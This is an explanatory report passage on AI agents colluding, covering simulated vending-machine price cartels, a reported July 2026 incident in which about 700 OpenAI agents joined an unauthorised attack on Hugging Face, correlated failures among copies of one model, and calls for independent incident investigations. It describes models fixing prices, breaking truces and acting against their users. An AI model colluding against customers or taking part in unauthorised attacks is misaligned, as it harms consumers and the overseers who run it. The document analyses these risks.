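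Some of these cartels were unreliable. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a simulation in which three models ran shops and bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed. If each shop would have sold 20 bottles at the agreed price, each would have made $13 by keeping the agreement. If customers always go to the cheapest shop, GPT-5.6 Sol would instead sell all 60 bottles and make $38.40.

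Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and then broke 11 truces over all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts would be easier to interpret if we knew how many truces each model joined. At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar agreements.

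A test that scored only how well the shops cooperated would count each broken truce as a failure, even though it made drinks cheaper for the simulated customers. Reliable cooperation among sellers helps customers only if the sellers agree on something customers also want, such as honouring refunds. Opus 5 paid out just $8.54 in refunds across six arena simulations.

These simulations put agents under unusual pressure. In the arena that Andon Labs used for Mythos Preview, agents were told they would be shut down if they earned too little, according to the web page *Andon Labs*. A model may also treat an imaginary shop as a game in which cheating hurts nobody. The results show that current models can form cartels when told to compete hard, and that some do so without anyone suggesting it, but not how often a model would do this in a real business with ordinary instructions.

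Andon Labs has also put language models in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Real customers could lose money at these machines, but seven are far too few to measure how often competing agents collude.

Customers may soon use agents of their own, but they could still be at a disadvantage because shopping agents have weaknesses that others can exploit. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents. These strategies complemented each other and left consumers worse off, even though the platforms and sellers never made an agreement. The paper also describes simulations in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, without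 messaging one another.

### Cooperation against people

When agents cooperate, the people who lose may include those who run them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These agents would have scored highly in an experiment that measured only how well they worked together. Cooperation among agents is therefore no evidence that they will cooperate with people. Such cooperation can even make disobedience more harmful, because a large group of agents can do more damage than one acting alone.

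Cooperation among humans can also harm outsiders, since gangs and cartels depend on loyalty. But a person who joins a criminal scheme usually has friends, a conscience or a fear of prison that might lead them to report it. Whether AI agents have any equivalent depends on how their developers trained them.

### Copies with the same fault

The similarity that might lead copies of an agent to cooperate also makes them likely to share mistakes. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a human manager with a 1% chance of misreading an unusual order. If the managers make mistakes independently, about ten will misread it. If all the shops instead use copies of one program, and there is a 1% chance that the order triggers a fault in it, usually no shop makes the mistake, but one time in a hundred every shop does. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases.

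Partial similarity is enough to cause trouble. If each of *n* agents errs with probability *p*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the share that err is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) ).

For the 1,000 shops, this is 0.3 percentage points when errors are independent and 10 points when they are identical. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 3 points. Adding more agents then hardly helps, because it shrinks only the part of the formula divided by *n*.

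Members of a mixed group can make up for one member's fault, but a group of copies can't because they all share it. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, Qwen tended to skip the last payment. Five Claudes made up for one Qwen doing this, whereas in groups of six Qwens, all six usually skipped it.

Real markets may contain more copies of the same pricing software than they appear to. Clark and Ershov discuss the possibility that rivals who buy from the same vendor could collude through its software, in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. If that software underestimated how readily customers would leave, every station using it would overcharge at once, and from the outside this shared error could look exactly like a cartel.

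One advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds one can correct every copy with a single update, while a company would have to retrain its human managers one by one. But a bad update spreads just as fast. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often deployed agents fail together.

### The limits of field evidence

Reports of what AI agents have done in use are a poor measure of their reliability, because an attack makes the news and a correctly paid invoice does not. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a collection of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The collection shows that such behaviour happens, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks attempted. Forty-four failures would be about one in 230 if there were 10,000 tasks,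 and about one in 230,000 if there were 10 million.

Silent collusion tends to go unreported because no single event draws attention to it, customers don't know what they would have paid otherwise, and the firms involved have no reason to complain. The public record may therefore overstate how often agents fail dramatically and miss most of the harm they do by raising prices.

A fair comparison with people also needs people who do the same job under the same conditions, and few reports include them. The petrol study comes closest, because some stations adopted the software and others didn't, but it compares stations rather than a program and the manager it replaced. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), in which those with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut competitors and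 got into more price wars. If that pattern holds, replacing a skilled manager with GPT-4 might make little difference to customers, but replacing a less skilled one could raise prices. Nobody has tested this by putting both kinds of manager and the model in the same market.

Firms hold most of the information that could settle these questions. Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, which is why Assad and colleagues had to infer who was using it. Even invited investigators depend on the company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a colleague from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI shared over a thousand transcripts, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI took out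 nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions.

METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder. These investigations would establish which models were involved and under what conditions, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training. Calculating a failure rate would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents complete without incident.
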